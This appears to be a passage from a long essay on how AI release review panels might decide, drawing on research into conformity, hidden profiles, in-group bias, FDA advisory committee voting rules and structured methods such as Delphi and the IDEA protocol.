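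Conformity may be weaker or stronger in a release review than in experiments on judging the length of lines. Reviewers are experts with a professional duty to object, which may make them less likely to conform. But the American experiments found more conformity when the group's wrong answer was closer to the right one, and much of what a panel decides is a matter of degree. A reviewer who can point to a log showing that a filter failed is like Asch's participants, who could see the right answer for themselves. A reviewer who thinks eight hours of attacks was too short a test has less evidence to cite when four colleagues think it was long enough.

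Panels are also large enough for the pressure to develop. Asch found little conformity when one or two people gave the wrong answer, a great deal when three did, and no further increase with more. Even a panel of four can contain a majority of three against one. In *Group Size and Conformity*, Bond (2005) examined 125 experiments and doubted that one rule covers all situations. The effect of a larger majority depended on whether people sat face to face and whether they answered in public. Bond also found that Asch's own reports disagree about the largest majority, which one version gives as 16 people and a reprint a year later gives as 10 to 15. The finding that pressure stops growing at three people is therefore shaky.

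Bond names two motives for conformity. Normative influence is the wish to avoid the group's disapproval, and it may change only what people say. Informational influence is the belief that the others know better, and it can change what people think. A secret ballot might therefore bring out a doubt that a reviewer kept quiet to avoid a quarrel, but probably not one that the reviewer gave up out of deference.

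Bond and Smith did not find a significant difference in conformity between public and private answers in Asch-type experiments, although only 14 of their 133 experiments used private answers. This is surprising because people in such experiments mostly change only what they say. Participants who answered privately had already learned the majority's answer, which a panel can avoid by collecting opinions before anyone speaks.

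One ally makes a person much less likely to conform. Bond left out experiments in which the majority was not unanimous, because conformity can almost disappear in them. The ally doesn't have to be very credible. In a study by Allen and Levine (1971), described in a Macmillan psychology textbook, conformity fell even when the other dissenter wore thick glasses and complained of not being able to see the lines well. If the same holds on a panel, a reviewer with a fairly weak objection could make it easier for a colleague with a strong one to speak. A devil's advocate may not have the same effect, because everyone knows they are playing a part.

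The best-known theory of how such pressure leads to bad decisions on important matters is groupthink, which the psychologist Irving Janis proposed in 1972. Janis studied American foreign policy failures such as the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, and argued that close-knit groups of advisers can come to value agreement above a realistic assessment of the alternatives. Members censor their own doubts, put pressure on anyone who objects, and mistake silence for consent. This could plausibly happen in a safety group whose members have worked together for years and face an approaching launch date.

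Janis's theory of groupthink is less well supported than its fame suggests. He chose most of his cases knowing that they had ended badly, and anyone who looks for suppressed doubts in a failed decision will usually find some. Successful decisions may involve as much self-censorship that nobody investigates. Laboratory tests have given mixed results, especially for the claim that close-knit groups are the most vulnerable. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, had groups solve a murder mystery. When every member had all the clues, groups of strangers were the most likely to name the right suspect. When each member held important clues that the others lacked, groups in which at least some members knew one another did better, apparently because they pooled what they knew while the strangers only added up their opinions. So a panel of old colleagues is not necessarily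 worse at discussion than a panel of strangers, even if its members are more likely to share blind spots.

### Unshared information

A panel can reach the wrong verdict even if nobody reasons badly or feels any pressure. Suppose three reviewers are deciding whether to release a model or delay it. Of eleven equally important findings, four (R1 to R4) favour release and seven (D1 to D7) favour delay. All three reviewers read the company's summary, which contains the four findings for release and one for delay. Each also studies a different technical appendix, which contains two more findings for delay.

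| Reviewer | Knows in favour of release | Knows in favour of delay | Prefers before the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologist | R1, R2, R3, R4 | D1, D2, D3 | Release |
| Security specialist | R1, R2, R3, R4 | D1, D4, D5 | Release |
| Statistician | R1, R2, R3, R4 | D1, D6, D7 | Release |
| All three together | R1, R2, R3, R4 | D1 to D7 | Delay |

Each reviewer knows four reasons for release and three for delay, and so prefers release, although together they know seven reasons for delay and four for release. Researchers call this a hidden profile. A vote can't reveal it, whether secret, simultaneous or unanimous. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* uses a similar example with three people judging a suspect, and notes that giving more weight to confident votes doesn't help either, since everyone is confident in the wrong verdict for the same reason. The three have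 to share their evidence.

The reviewers may not share everything they know even if they want to. Suppose that each reviewer has a 40% chance of mentioning any finding they have read. A finding that all three know has three chances to come up, so it comes up 78% of the time, while a finding that only one of them knows comes up 40% of the time. On average, the reviewers will then hear 3.1 of the four reasons for release and 3.2 of the seven reasons for delay. Since the two sides sound almost equal and all three reviewers came in preferring release, they will probably choose it.

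Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, created the standard experiment on this problem, and the table above follows one of their examples. Students in groups of four chose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral ones and four bad ones. The other two each had four good points, eight neutral ones and four bad ones. When everyone read the full profiles, 83% of the 18 groups chose A. In the other 38 groups, each student read all of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones, though the four students together had all the information. Of those groups, 18% chose A.

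Discussion reinforced the mistake, even though the researchers had told students that others might have information they lacked. In the version where the information pointed most students towards candidate B, 61% preferred B before the discussion and 75% afterwards. Students also remembered more good points about the winning candidate after the discussion, though most students had known those points from the start.

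Disagreement did not make groups more likely to discover A's merits, although Stasser and Titus had expected it to. In some groups, they arranged the information so that two members would lean towards B and two towards the third candidate, C. All seven groups that chose A despite the divided information happened to include at least two members who preferred A at the outset. In a release review, two reviewers who disagree about which safeguard to add may likewise never ask whether the model should be released at all.

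*I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) summarises a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012). Groups that pooled more of their unshared information made better decisions (correlation of 0.56). The share of discussion spent on unshared information correlated more weakly with decision quality (0.25). These correlations may partly reflect more capable groups both sharing more and deciding better. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, the same meta-analysis found groups eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the profile was hidden than when everyone had all the information.

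Low stakes don't seem to explain why students fail. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups still usually chose the worse option when the researchers paid them to find the better one. Experience doesn't seem to prevent this either. In *Quality of group decisions by board members*, Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021) gave a hidden profile to 141 supervisory and managing board members of Dutch nonprofit organisations, who worked in groups of three to choose a manager. Of the 42 groups that reached a decision, eight (19%) chose the best candidate. Before the study, eight other board members had read the complete profiles, and all of them picked that candidate.

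In 35 of the 42 groups, at least two members preferred the same candidate before the discussion, and 29 of those groups chose that candidate. The groups were fairly confident in their decisions, and their confidence was unrelated to whether they were right. But they had only 15 minutes to discuss the candidates and had to rely on memory, because the researchers had taken back the profiles first. Reviewers of a model can usually go back to the file and ask for more tests, so they should do better than these board members, though it is hard to know by how much.

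Forgetting to mention information only partly explains why groups choose wrongly. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt had individuals read partial information about job candidates and then the record of a discussion in which a group exchanged everything. These individuals still hardly ever found the best candidate, even though no group was present to pressure them or settle the matter too early. They judged the new information in light of the preference they had already formed. A reviewer who has already decided that a model is safe may see a colleague's worrying result as a flaw in the colleague's test.

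Hearing other people's preferences also makes a wrong verdict more likely. Nicholson and colleagues describe experiments by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) in which 61% of participants solved a hidden profile when they did not know what the other members of their group preferred, compared with 28% of those who were told. Those who were told did worse even when one of the stated preferences was for the best option. Among face-to-face groups, 40% succeeded when members had to exchange facts before preferences, compared with 7% when they began with preferences. It therefore seems a bad idea to open a release meeting by asking everyone whether they are for or against, even if they all answer honestly.

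### In-group preference

Release panel members also know who ran the tests and who is raising the objection. In an internal review, the tests often come from colleagues, whose results a reviewer may accept more readily than an outside assessor's. The reviewer may ask the outsider reasonable questions, such as whether they tested the right version of the model, but asking only outsiders is biased. This bias is easier to see over many reviews than in one.

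In-group preference can also make panelists' errors more correlated. If five employees each trust the same colleague's test, a flaw in that test will affect all five votes, even if the employees have different training. And if the only person who knows of a problem is an outsider, the panel may give the warning little weight.

Conformity experiments offer some indirect evidence on how likeness affects group pressure. In the American studies, Bond and Smith found that people gave in less to a majority from a group they did not belong to than to other majorities. The difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation, compared with an average conformity effect of about nine tenths. It was no longer significant once they included all countries and took cultural values into account. If the American result carries over to panels, an outside reviewer may find it easier than an employee to resist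 a majority of employees, but employees may also find it easier to dismiss a majority of outsiders.

People also judge those who agree with them more favourably, which is closer to similarity bias. In experiments by Mojzisch and others (2014), described by Nicholson and colleagues, participants exchanged information with a fictitious partner. They rated both the partner and their own competence more highly when the information supported the choice they already preferred. Favourable feedback then led people to discuss more of the information that suited their preferences. Panel members who arrive with the same opinion may likewise come to think more highly of each other's judgement without anyone having checked it.

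Scientific peer review is a closer parallel, because reviewers judge other people's evidence and often know who produced it. Dakota Murray and colleagues analysed papers submitted to the life sciences journal eLife between 2012 and 2017. Papers were more likely to be accepted when reviewers and authors had the same gender and, for many countries, when they came from the same country. Papers with a man as last author, usually the head of the laboratory, were accepted more often overall, and their advantage was largest when all the reviewers were men.

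The researchers had no independent measure of how good the papers were, so they could not establish that reviewers favoured people like themselves. Reviewers might, for example, have judged papers from their own country more accurately because they knew the methods used there better. The study also concerned gender and nationality, whereas the likeness that matters most in a release review may be a shared employer. Employees on a release panel often have a financial interest in approval because many of them own shares in the company, while a biologist who reviews a paper for eLife rarely has a financial interest in its acceptance.

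## Does it matter whether panel members vote in turn or all at once?

In theory, panels whose members vote in turn reach more unanimous but less reliable verdicts than panels that vote all at once. The best real-world test comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which changed the voting rule for its advisory committees in 2007. The FDA consults these groups of outside experts on its harder decisions about whether companies may sell a drug or medical device. A committee reads files from the maker and the agency, questions both, and gives advice that the agency can ignore.

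Panos Markou and Tian Heong Chan report in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* (*Management Science*) that the FDA followed 82% of its panels' majority recommendations and 97% of their unanimous ones. Unanimity therefore carries extra weight, so it matters whether all the experts agreed or a few agreed and the rest went along.

The FDA appoints about eleven members to an advisory committee for four years and adds specialists for particular meetings, so usually between 6 and 18 people vote (Urfalino and Costa, 2010, *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs’ Advisory Committees*). During a meeting, which lasts about a day, company and agency staff present their data, and members question them and talk among themselves. The committee then votes on questions that the FDA wrote beforehand, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA publishes a verbatim transcript of the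 meeting.

Until mid-2007, members voted aloud around the table, often adding a comment or a reason. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the doctor who had to go first told the chair, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." Under the new rule, everyone votes at the same moment, at first by raising hands and later by pressing a button. Members then say how they voted and why.

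The FDA explained the change with research on herding, including Banerjee's model, and said it worried that early votes could create "momentum". Urfalino and Costa describe the pressure behind it. In 2005 a joint committee narrowly favoured allowing Vioxx back on the market after its maker had withdrawn it, and the New York Times then learned that ten of the 32 members had financial ties to drug companies. Critics suspected that conformity on the committees worked in the industry's favour. Not all committees adopted the new procedure smoothly. In December 2007, members of one panel found an unfamiliar voting device next to their microphones, and Pink Sheet's *Stand Up and Be Counted* suggested that not everyone had been told about the change.

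### How many votes were herd votes?

Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, collected 10,466 yes and no votes that committee members cast on 813 questions about new drugs from 1996 to August 2014. Members voted in turn on 375 of the questions and all at once on 438. The vote was unanimous on 48% of the questions when members voted in turn and 29% when they voted at once. The average majority was 87% of members when they voted in turn and 84% when they voted at once, so the typical difference was one or two dissenters rather than an evenly split committee. When they voted in turn, members were also about six percentage points more likely to vote the same way as the person just before them.

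This pattern fits herding but doesn't prove it, because experts who look at the same clear evidence will also agree. Newham and Midjord therefore built a statistical model of how each member decides. In the model, every question has a right answer that nobody can see. Public facts, such as the opinion of the FDA's own reviewer, give all members the same starting probability that the answer is yes. Each member also forms a private assessment, which may be wrong, and votes yes if the two together raise that probability above a threshold, which averaged 58% across members. Some members, called herd types, also take into account the votes they have heard.

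Suppose that yes and no are equally likely at the start, and that private assessments run from 0 (strongly against the drug) to 1 (strongly for it). With the average values that Newham and Midjord estimated, the first voter says yes if their assessment is above 0.56. A herd type voting second needs an assessment of only 0.27 to say yes if the first voter said yes, but 0.75 if the first voter said no. A herd type whose assessment is 0.40 would therefore vote no alone but yes after hearing a yes, which is a herd vote.

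Members may agree because the public facts are clear, because their private assessments are accurate, or because they copy each other. Nobody can copy a vote when all members vote at once, so those meetings show how much agreement the first two causes produce on their own. Newham and Midjord then looked at the order of the votes in the older meetings, where members voted in turn. Two drugs might have equally good evidence, but the first three voters happen to favour one and oppose the other. If nobody copies, the remaining members should split in much the same way on both drugs. If some members copy, the later votes will lean towards the early ones, and the strength of the lean indicates how many members are herd types.

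By this method, 48% of members were herd types, but only about 9% of the votes cast in turn were herd votes. Herd types abandoned their own view only about one time in five, because their assessment often agreed with the earlier votes or was too firm for those votes to change. An earlier version, *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees* (2018), put these figures at 46% and 17%.

Changing even 9% of votes is enough to affect how united a committee appears, because one changed vote can remove the only dissenter. In Newham and Midjord's simulations of evenly balanced questions, committees were unanimous 25% of the time when members voted in turn and 9% of the time when they voted all at once.

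Temporary members, whom the FDA brings in for a single meeting, were more prone to herding than regular members, with an estimated 55% in the model's herd type against 38%. Newham and Midjord suggest that people who attend often are harder to influence. They also found that first-time members were more likely to vote with the majority of those who had already voted. Patient representatives seemed the least prone to herding, at 32%, though that estimate is uncertain. Gender and education made little difference.

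The transcripts occasionally show a member openly going along with the others. In 2003 a committee was asked whether it could dismiss a side effect of the lung drug Ariflo as a safety concern. One member thought everyone should answer no, given the reservations they had expressed, but voted yes "to go along with what I have heard here so far". The official result was twelve votes to none.

Newham and Midjord calculate that a committee is more likely to reach the right answer when members vote simultaneously than when they vote in turn. Herds usually form around the correct answer, but the rare wrong herds lower accuracy enough to make voting in turn worse overall. The advantage of simultaneous voting is larger when members' private assessments are less accurate, and when members prone to herding naively assume that nobody before them was copying.

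These estimates have two weaknesses. Newham and Midjord infer members' accuracy partly from how often they agree, without comparing the votes with what later happened to the drugs, so if all the experts share a mistake, the model counts their agreement as skill. The model also includes only votes, whereas members under the old rule often gave reasons too. Some of the 9% may therefore reflect legitimate persuasion, which a committee would want to keep.

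### Did the discussion change too?

The model also assumes that members discussed the drugs in the same way under both rules, but Markou and Chan argue that they did not. Committee members learn one another's opinions either by asking, which takes effort and can expose their own ignorance, or by listening to the votes. A heart specialist who expects to hear the statistician's vote and reasons before voting has less need to question the statistician beforehand. When everyone votes at once, the specialist has to learn the statistician's opinion during the discussion.

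The two researchers analysed the transcripts of 563 meetings on drugs and devices from 1999 to 2016, which included 1,091 votes. They measured how varied each discussion was by using software that places words with similar meanings close together in a space of 100 dimensions, then calculating how widely the meeting's words were spread. A meeting that discussed heart attacks, liver damage, missed doses and use in children would cover a larger region than one that discussed only heart attacks.

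Discussions became more varied after the switch. The average spread along each dimension rose by about 3%, after the researchers accounted for features of the product, the meeting and the members. The rise came as a jump between 2006 and 2008 rather than as a gradual trend, which fits a change of rule. However, the measure cannot distinguish useful information from digressions, so a committee that uncovered a hidden safety problem could score the same as one that wandered off the subject.

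Members also addressed more of their questions to fellow voting members (9.9%, up from 8.0%), and speaking time became more even. According to a language-analysis program, members spoke more positively and spontaneously and differed less in how much status their words projected. The program's formula is proprietary, so the changes in questions and speaking time are better evidence.

Unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26%, or 19 points. With the same adjustments, the estimated fall is about 12 points, from 44.5% to 32.1%. Roughly a third of the raw fall was therefore associated with other differences between the two periods, such as the kinds of products under review and who sat on the committees.

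### Why did unanimity fall?

The FDA expected simultaneous voting to make votes more independent, and Newham and Midjord's results support that explanation. Markou and Chan think the switch to simultaneous voting mattered more because it improved the discussion before the vote. In their statistical model, the switch lowers the log-odds of a unanimous vote by 0.528. When they add the variety of the discussion to the model, the direct effect shrinks to 0.247 and is no longer statistically significant. By their calculation, better discussion accounts for 52.5% of the effect.

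Herding may still play a part. The remaining effect of 0.247 has a standard error of 0.230, so the data are compatible with anything from no herding to herding as large as the whole original effect. It is also unclear whether varied discussion caused members to disagree. A drug with a modest benefit and puzzling liver results gives a committee more to discuss and more reasons to split, whether members vote in turn or all at once. The researchers adjusted for several signs of difficulty, such as special FDA designations, but these can't capture everything that makes a case hard.

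The switch probably both enriched discussion and reduced herding, but nobody has established how large each effect was. Richer discussion can't easily explain why late votes used to lean towards early ones, and herding during the vote can't explain why speaking time evened out hours before it. The FDA's committees give good reason to think that discussion matters. Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, modelled their meetings from 2007 to 2020 and estimated that cutting discussion time would generally make recommendations much less accurate. However, those meetings all took place around or after the switch, so they can't be used to compare the two rules directly. The model also assumes that members learn only from public answers and hold no private information, which is the opposite of Newham and Midjord's assumption.

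Urfalino and Costa offer a third explanation. The reform that replaced voting in turn with voting at once also replaced spoken votes with silent ones. A member voting aloud can say "yes, but only for children", which the committee will probably record as a yes, whereas a member pressing a button has to choose yes, no or abstain. On this account, some of the disagreement already existed before the reform but didn't show up in the vote counts.

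The 2006 vote on Celebrex for children with arthritis shows how this could happen. Asked whether the data showed the drug to be safe, seven members voted yes, eight voted no and one abstained. Four of the seven said yes only for the short period that the trial had covered. Another member asked whether they could vote yes for the short term and no for the long term. The chair wanted a simple answer, so that member voted no, despite having the same opinion as the four.

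Urfalino and Costa compared 38 votes by six committees from 2005 to July 2007 with 83 votes by the same committees from then until the end of 2009. Unanimity fell from 45% to 36%. This drop is smaller than in the longer studies and could easily be chance with so few votes. The share of votes in which at least three-quarters of the members agreed barely changed, from 69% to 71%. Abstentions rose from 4 of 737 individual votes to 51 of 1,236. Members who would once have voted a hesitant yes may have abstained instead.

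Abstentions could explain part of the fall in unanimity because Markou and Chan count a vote as unanimous only if nobody abstains. If each member of a committee of fifteen had an independent 4% chance of abstaining, at least one would abstain almost half the time. Abstentions probably cluster on difficult questions, so the effect would be smaller. Newham and Midjord's data consist of yes and no votes, and unanimity still fell by 19 points, so abstentions are unlikely to explain most of the change.

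The transcripts give only limited support to the idea that members copied votes given without reasons. Urfalino and Costa found 15 cases in which members changed their vote, ten of them in a single repeat vote on the painkiller Bextra. The other five followed comments by earlier voters or a new round of discussion. But Urfalino and Costa point out that a member who had privately meant to vote no and then voted yes would leave no trace in the transcripts. Newham and Midjord try to estimate these silent changes with a model.

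A silent vote does not record the conditions that members attach to their votes, so the FDA asks members to explain afterwards. In 1992 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, considered having members vote on a scale from one to nine instead, which would have shown how firmly each one held a view. The committee was intrigued but found the idea too novel to recommend. A scale can work with simultaneous voting, so a panel can have votes that are both independent and more detailed.

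### Did the committees give better advice?

Fewer unanimous votes are an improvement only if the recommendations get better. Markou and Chan therefore looked at drugs that a committee had recommended and the FDA had approved, for signs that the committee had missed a danger. They counted drugs that left the market because they were unsafe or ineffective, or that received a new or stronger boxed warning, the FDA's most serious label warning.

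| Outcome | Members voted in turn | Members voted at once |
|---|---|---|
| Drug later left the market | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Approved without a boxed warning, received one later | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Approved with a boxed warning, received a stronger one later | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |
| Committee recommended approval, among all drugs it reviewed | 78 of 116 (67.2%) | 155 of 215 (72.1%) |

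The committees recommended a slightly larger share of drugs than before, so they did not achieve this by rejecting more drugs. Nobody can tell whether they also rejected fewer good drugs, because rejected drugs rarely reach patients.

Only 11 drugs in the sample left the market. If the committees had been equally good in both periods, a gap at least as large as the one between 6 of 70 and 5 of 145 would arise by chance about 18% of the time. The fall in new boxed warnings is much too large to be likely by chance, but there are alternative explanations besides chance.

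Drugs reviewed in 2015 also had many fewer years to reveal side effects than drugs reviewed in 2000. Markou and Chan account for this with a survival model, which compares drugs after the same length of time. The risk of a new boxed warning was still about 94% lower after the switch to simultaneous voting. The estimate for withdrawals also favoured simultaneous voting but was not statistically significant. The estimate for stronger warnings favoured sequential voting but was extremely uncertain.

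The 94% fall is probably an overestimate. The fall in the raw figures is about 73%, and the survival model had to estimate the effects of more than a dozen other factors from 20 warnings, which makes its results unstable. The model also can't correct for changes in how the FDA issues warnings. Among approved drugs, 39% carried a boxed warning from the start in the earlier period and 53% in the later one. If the FDA had become readier to attach warnings at approval, fewer drugs would need one afterwards, even if the committees had become no better at spotting dangers. Markou and Chan regard a warning at approval as a sign that the committee had spotted the danger. That may also be true, but the FDA makes the final decision about labels.

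The larger difficulty is that the FDA gave the new rule to all its committees at about the same time, so the results can only be compared with those from earlier years. Anything else that changed around 2007 could be responsible for the differences. In the same period the FDA tightened its limits on members' conflicts of interest, and Congress was drafting a new law on the agency's scope and funding. The Vioxx affair had also given experts and officials a reason to take safety more seriously.

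The kinds of products that reached the committees may have changed as well. *PMA Advisory Panels* (2019), from the Food and Drug Law Institute (FDLI), covers device panels, which switched to holding three votes on each product. The FDA approved 48 of the 52 devices that went through this system, a higher rate than under the old one, and FDLI concluded that the FDA generally sent panels only applications that were already fairly strong. If something similar happened with drugs, later ones would have turned out safer regardless of the voting rule. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, published in *JAMA Health Forum*, reports that the number of drug committees the FDA consulted fell between 2010 and 2021.

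Markou and Chan tested several of these possibilities. Their main conclusions held when they looked only at the three years on either side of the switch, when they compared meetings with the same chair, and when they kept only committees in which three-quarters of the members had served both before and after. They also dropped 23 meetings that voted by raised hands, because members could glance around. They dropped every vote after the first in a meeting as well, because members had already seen how their colleagues voted. Public interest in the committees, measured by Google searches and Wall Street Journal articles, did not change significantly.

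These tests make it fairly likely that the new rule changed how members voted and talked, but they support the claim that drugs became safer much less strongly. Restricting the analysis to a few years can't help much when there were only 11 withdrawals in 17 years, and stable membership doesn't rule out a change in the drugs themselves. An effect on safety is plausible, and the estimate favors simultaneous voting, but a company should not expect it to cut errors by anything like the percentages in the table.

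### The order of speaking

Even a simultaneous vote follows a discussion in which somebody has to speak first. Broniatowski's *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* covers the FDA panel on heart and circulatory devices from 1997 to 2005, including only meetings in which at least one member disagreed with the majority. Seating determined the order in which members spoke and voted. Members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, whether the panel voted in turn or all at once.

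Broniatowski found more dissent at the end of the voting order, whereas herding during the vote would produce less dissent there. In the earlier example of five reviewers who vote in turn and all follow a clear lead, the last voter is never in the minority. If only half the members follow such a lead, the last voter is in the minority about 14% of the time and the first voter 23%.

One explanation is that members influenced each other earlier, during the discussion. If the first speaker says that a trial was too short and several undecided colleagues adopt the point, the first speaker ends up in a majority that they helped to create. A ninth speaker with a different view then finds that most of the panel has already decided, and dissents alone. Voting all at once keeps members from hearing each other's votes, but they have already heard the first speaker's argument. This would explain why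 the pattern appeared under both voting rules.

Another explanation is that seats were not assigned at random. If a panel gave its lead reviewers the early seats and put its more unusual specialists at the end, the late speakers might have dissented in any order. Newham and Midjord found no link between voting order and members' observable characteristics on drug committees, which counts somewhat against this idea. A single device panel could have worked differently, though. In their data, a member's seat also had almost no effect on whether the member voted with the majority of votes cast so far.

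The evidence for simultaneous votes is weaker than for votes in turn. It only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, with a 0.045 probability that chance alone would produce such a result. It also shows that the panel held some simultaneous votes before 2007, so no single date fully separates the FDA's two voting methods. Markou and Chan treat the votes at all earlier meetings as taken in turn. If some device panels were already voting at once, the comparison would tend to understate the effect of the rule.

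Speaking more does not seem to make members agree. *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* covers 49 meetings between 2011 and 2016, after the switch. Members who spoke more were more likely to vote against the majority or abstain. They may have tried and failed to persuade their colleagues, or they may have had more to explain. Women and members who were neither doctors nor statisticians spoke less than doctors, so if speaking time became more equal after 2007, it did not become fully equal.

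Broniatowski argued that committees should learn how the first speaker's influence works and use it, rather than try to eliminate it. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS, 2013) suggested that the FDA might randomise the speaking order. That would stop the same people from having the advantage every time, though whoever spoke first at a given meeting would still have it.

### When voting in turn might help

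Some economists have argued that the FDA drew the wrong lesson from the theory of herding. *Good Information Cascades* (Wiedman 2014) models a committee of stronger and weaker experts advising a decision-maker who doesn't know which are which. When members vote in turn, the weaker experts copy the person before them, while the stronger ones mostly trust their own judgement. A member who breaks a run of identical votes must therefore be one of the stronger experts, so the decision-maker can give that vote more weight.

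Suppose a committee has three members. Weaker experts are right 70% of the time, stronger ones are always right, and each member is equally likely to be either. If all three vote at once, the majority is right 94% of the time. If they vote in turn and weaker experts copy the previous vote, the decision-maker can trust anyone who contradicts it. The decision is then wrong only when all three are weaker experts and the first makes a mistake, so it is right 96% of the time.

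Voting in turn loses its advantage if stronger experts are rare. If only one member in ten is a stronger expert, the panel is right 82% of the time when members vote at once and 78% when they vote in turn, because weaker members copy earlier votes instead of using their own assessments, and there is seldom a stronger expert to correct them. In Wiedman's full model, where stronger experts can also be wrong, they start to copy too when they are very common, and voting at once is again better. Voting in turn therefore helps only when the share of stronger experts is in a middle range, which a company would have trouble recognising in advance.

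The FDA's committees meet the conditions of Wiedman's argument to a small extent, since Newham and Midjord estimate that regular members are more accurate and herd less than other members. But when they compare the two rules for someone who takes the order of the votes into account, as Wiedman's decision-maker does, simultaneous voting still does better on average. A chief executive who sees only the final count would get even less from voting in turn, because the count does not show who broke a run of identical votes.

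## Do independent first judgements and organised dissent help?

A simultaneous vote stops members from copying one another's votes, but an FDA committee has usually talked for most of a day before it votes. Earlier in the process, members can write down a judgement before they hear anyone else's, or someone can argue against the view that is gaining support. Psychologists and forecasters have tested both methods for decades, though mostly on students and mostly with questions that have a known answer.

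### Delphi, nominal groups and IDEA

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, designed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get better forecasts from experts than a meeting would produce. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) defines the method by four features: the experts stay anonymous to one another, they answer in several rounds, a facilitator controls what they learn between rounds, and the result is an average of their final answers.

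In the classic version, the experts first say which issues matter, and the facilitator turns their replies into a questionnaire that each expert answers with numbers. The facilitator then sends back the median and the range covering the middle half of the answers, and may ask anyone outside that range to give reasons anonymously. Everyone answers again, and the rounds continue until the answers settle, usually after about three rounds. Laboratory studies often leave out the open first round and the written reasons, so many of them have tested a simplified version of RAND's method.

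In the nominal group technique, members first write their estimates alone, then discuss the problem face to face, then write final estimates alone. The group's answer is the average or median of the final estimates. Researchers also call this method "estimate-talk-estimate".

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) borrows from both. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tried it on 14 forecasts about Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as how many coral-eating starfish divers would count on one reef. Participants had two weeks to study the questions and send in private estimates. The researchers randomly assigned participants to groups of nine or ten and sent each group a graph of its members' estimates without names. The groups discussed the graphs by email for ten days, with a facilitator passing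 on the comments. Participants then sent second private estimates, which the researchers averaged.

For each question, participants gave a best estimate, a lower and an upper bound, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. The researchers rescaled every range to 80% confidence to make them comparable. For example, a release reviewer might expect testers to get past a model's safeguards in 20% of attempts, give a range of 10% to 40%, and be 60% confident in that range. The facilitator would multiply the distance from the best estimate to each bound by 80/60, which gives a range of about 7% to 47%. The wider range would show the reviewer's colleagues how uncertain the estimate is.

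Discussion in IDEA clarifies what a question means and what evidence exists, and the facilitator does not push for agreement. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues explain in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that people may have to reveal their first estimates in a face-to-face discussion, but that keeping their second estimates anonymous largely protects them from dominant colleagues. Experts have also used the protocol outside forecasting research. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, participants proposed emerging issues, scored them anonymously, discussed them and scored them again.

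### Are these methods better than a meeting?

Delphi groups have usually been more accurate than open meetings, but the studies are few and the margin is often small. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) counted five studies that favoured Delphi over ordinary discussion, one that favoured discussion, and two ties. Twelve studies favoured Delphi over a simple average of judgements from people who never interacted, two favoured the average, and two were ties. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured methods.

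Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, pointed out that two of the studies in the comparison with meetings had not measured the accuracy of numerical estimates. Without those two studies, the score is three to one. They then ran their own experiment with 227 students in 44 groups. Each group estimated ten percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 or over in 2000, given that the share was 4.1% in 1900.

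Open meetings were off by 7.2 percentage points on average, compared with 5.9 for nominal groups and 5.6 for Delphi groups. With only 11 groups per method, differences of this size could be due to chance. Delphi groups were clearly more accurate than meetings on two questions and never clearly less accurate. Only Delphi clearly improved on the average of members' estimates from before they interacted. The students who met face to face liked the process better than the Delphi students did, but they had the least confidence in their group's answers.

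The experiment's conditions favoured meetings. The students had no boss in the room and were unlikely to know anything special about the population of Australia, so there was little pressure to conform and little knowledge to pool. Graefe and Armstrong expect structured methods to do relatively better where members differ in rank and expertise, as they do on a release panel. That is plausible, but their data can't show whether it is true.

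The written reasons seem to matter more than the numbers. In a 1996 experiment that Rowe and Wright describe, some participants received the group's average between rounds, some received the others' reasons without an average, and some received nothing. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts least often, but their changes tended to improve accuracy. The others made larger changes that did not tend to improve accuracy. A facilitator who sends a release panel only the average risk score may recreate the pressure to conform that the method is supposed to remove.

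The IDEA studies used people with more relevant knowledge. In the reef study, 58 of the 76 participants stayed for the second round, and 44 of them changed at least one best estimate. Of those 44, 36 became more accurate overall. Some of the gains came from correcting simple mistakes. One participant changed an estimate of 60 starfish to 0.6 after seeing the others' answers, and the divers later counted 0.14. Group averages improved much less than individual estimates, because only one or two people in a group changed their answer to any given question. Six of the eight groups became slightly more accurate and two slightly less.

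Hanea and colleagues report similar results from a four-year forecasting tournament, where 150 participants answered questions such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan by April 2013. Most participants who changed their forecasts after discussion moved closer to the actual outcome. People who commented more and shared more sources also made better forecasts, though they may simply have been more diligent.

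Neither study had a control group that gave second estimates without a discussion in between, so reconsidering the question may explain part of the improvement. *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017), from the same research group, found that the protocol performed well compared with an equally weighted average of forecasts and with a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome.

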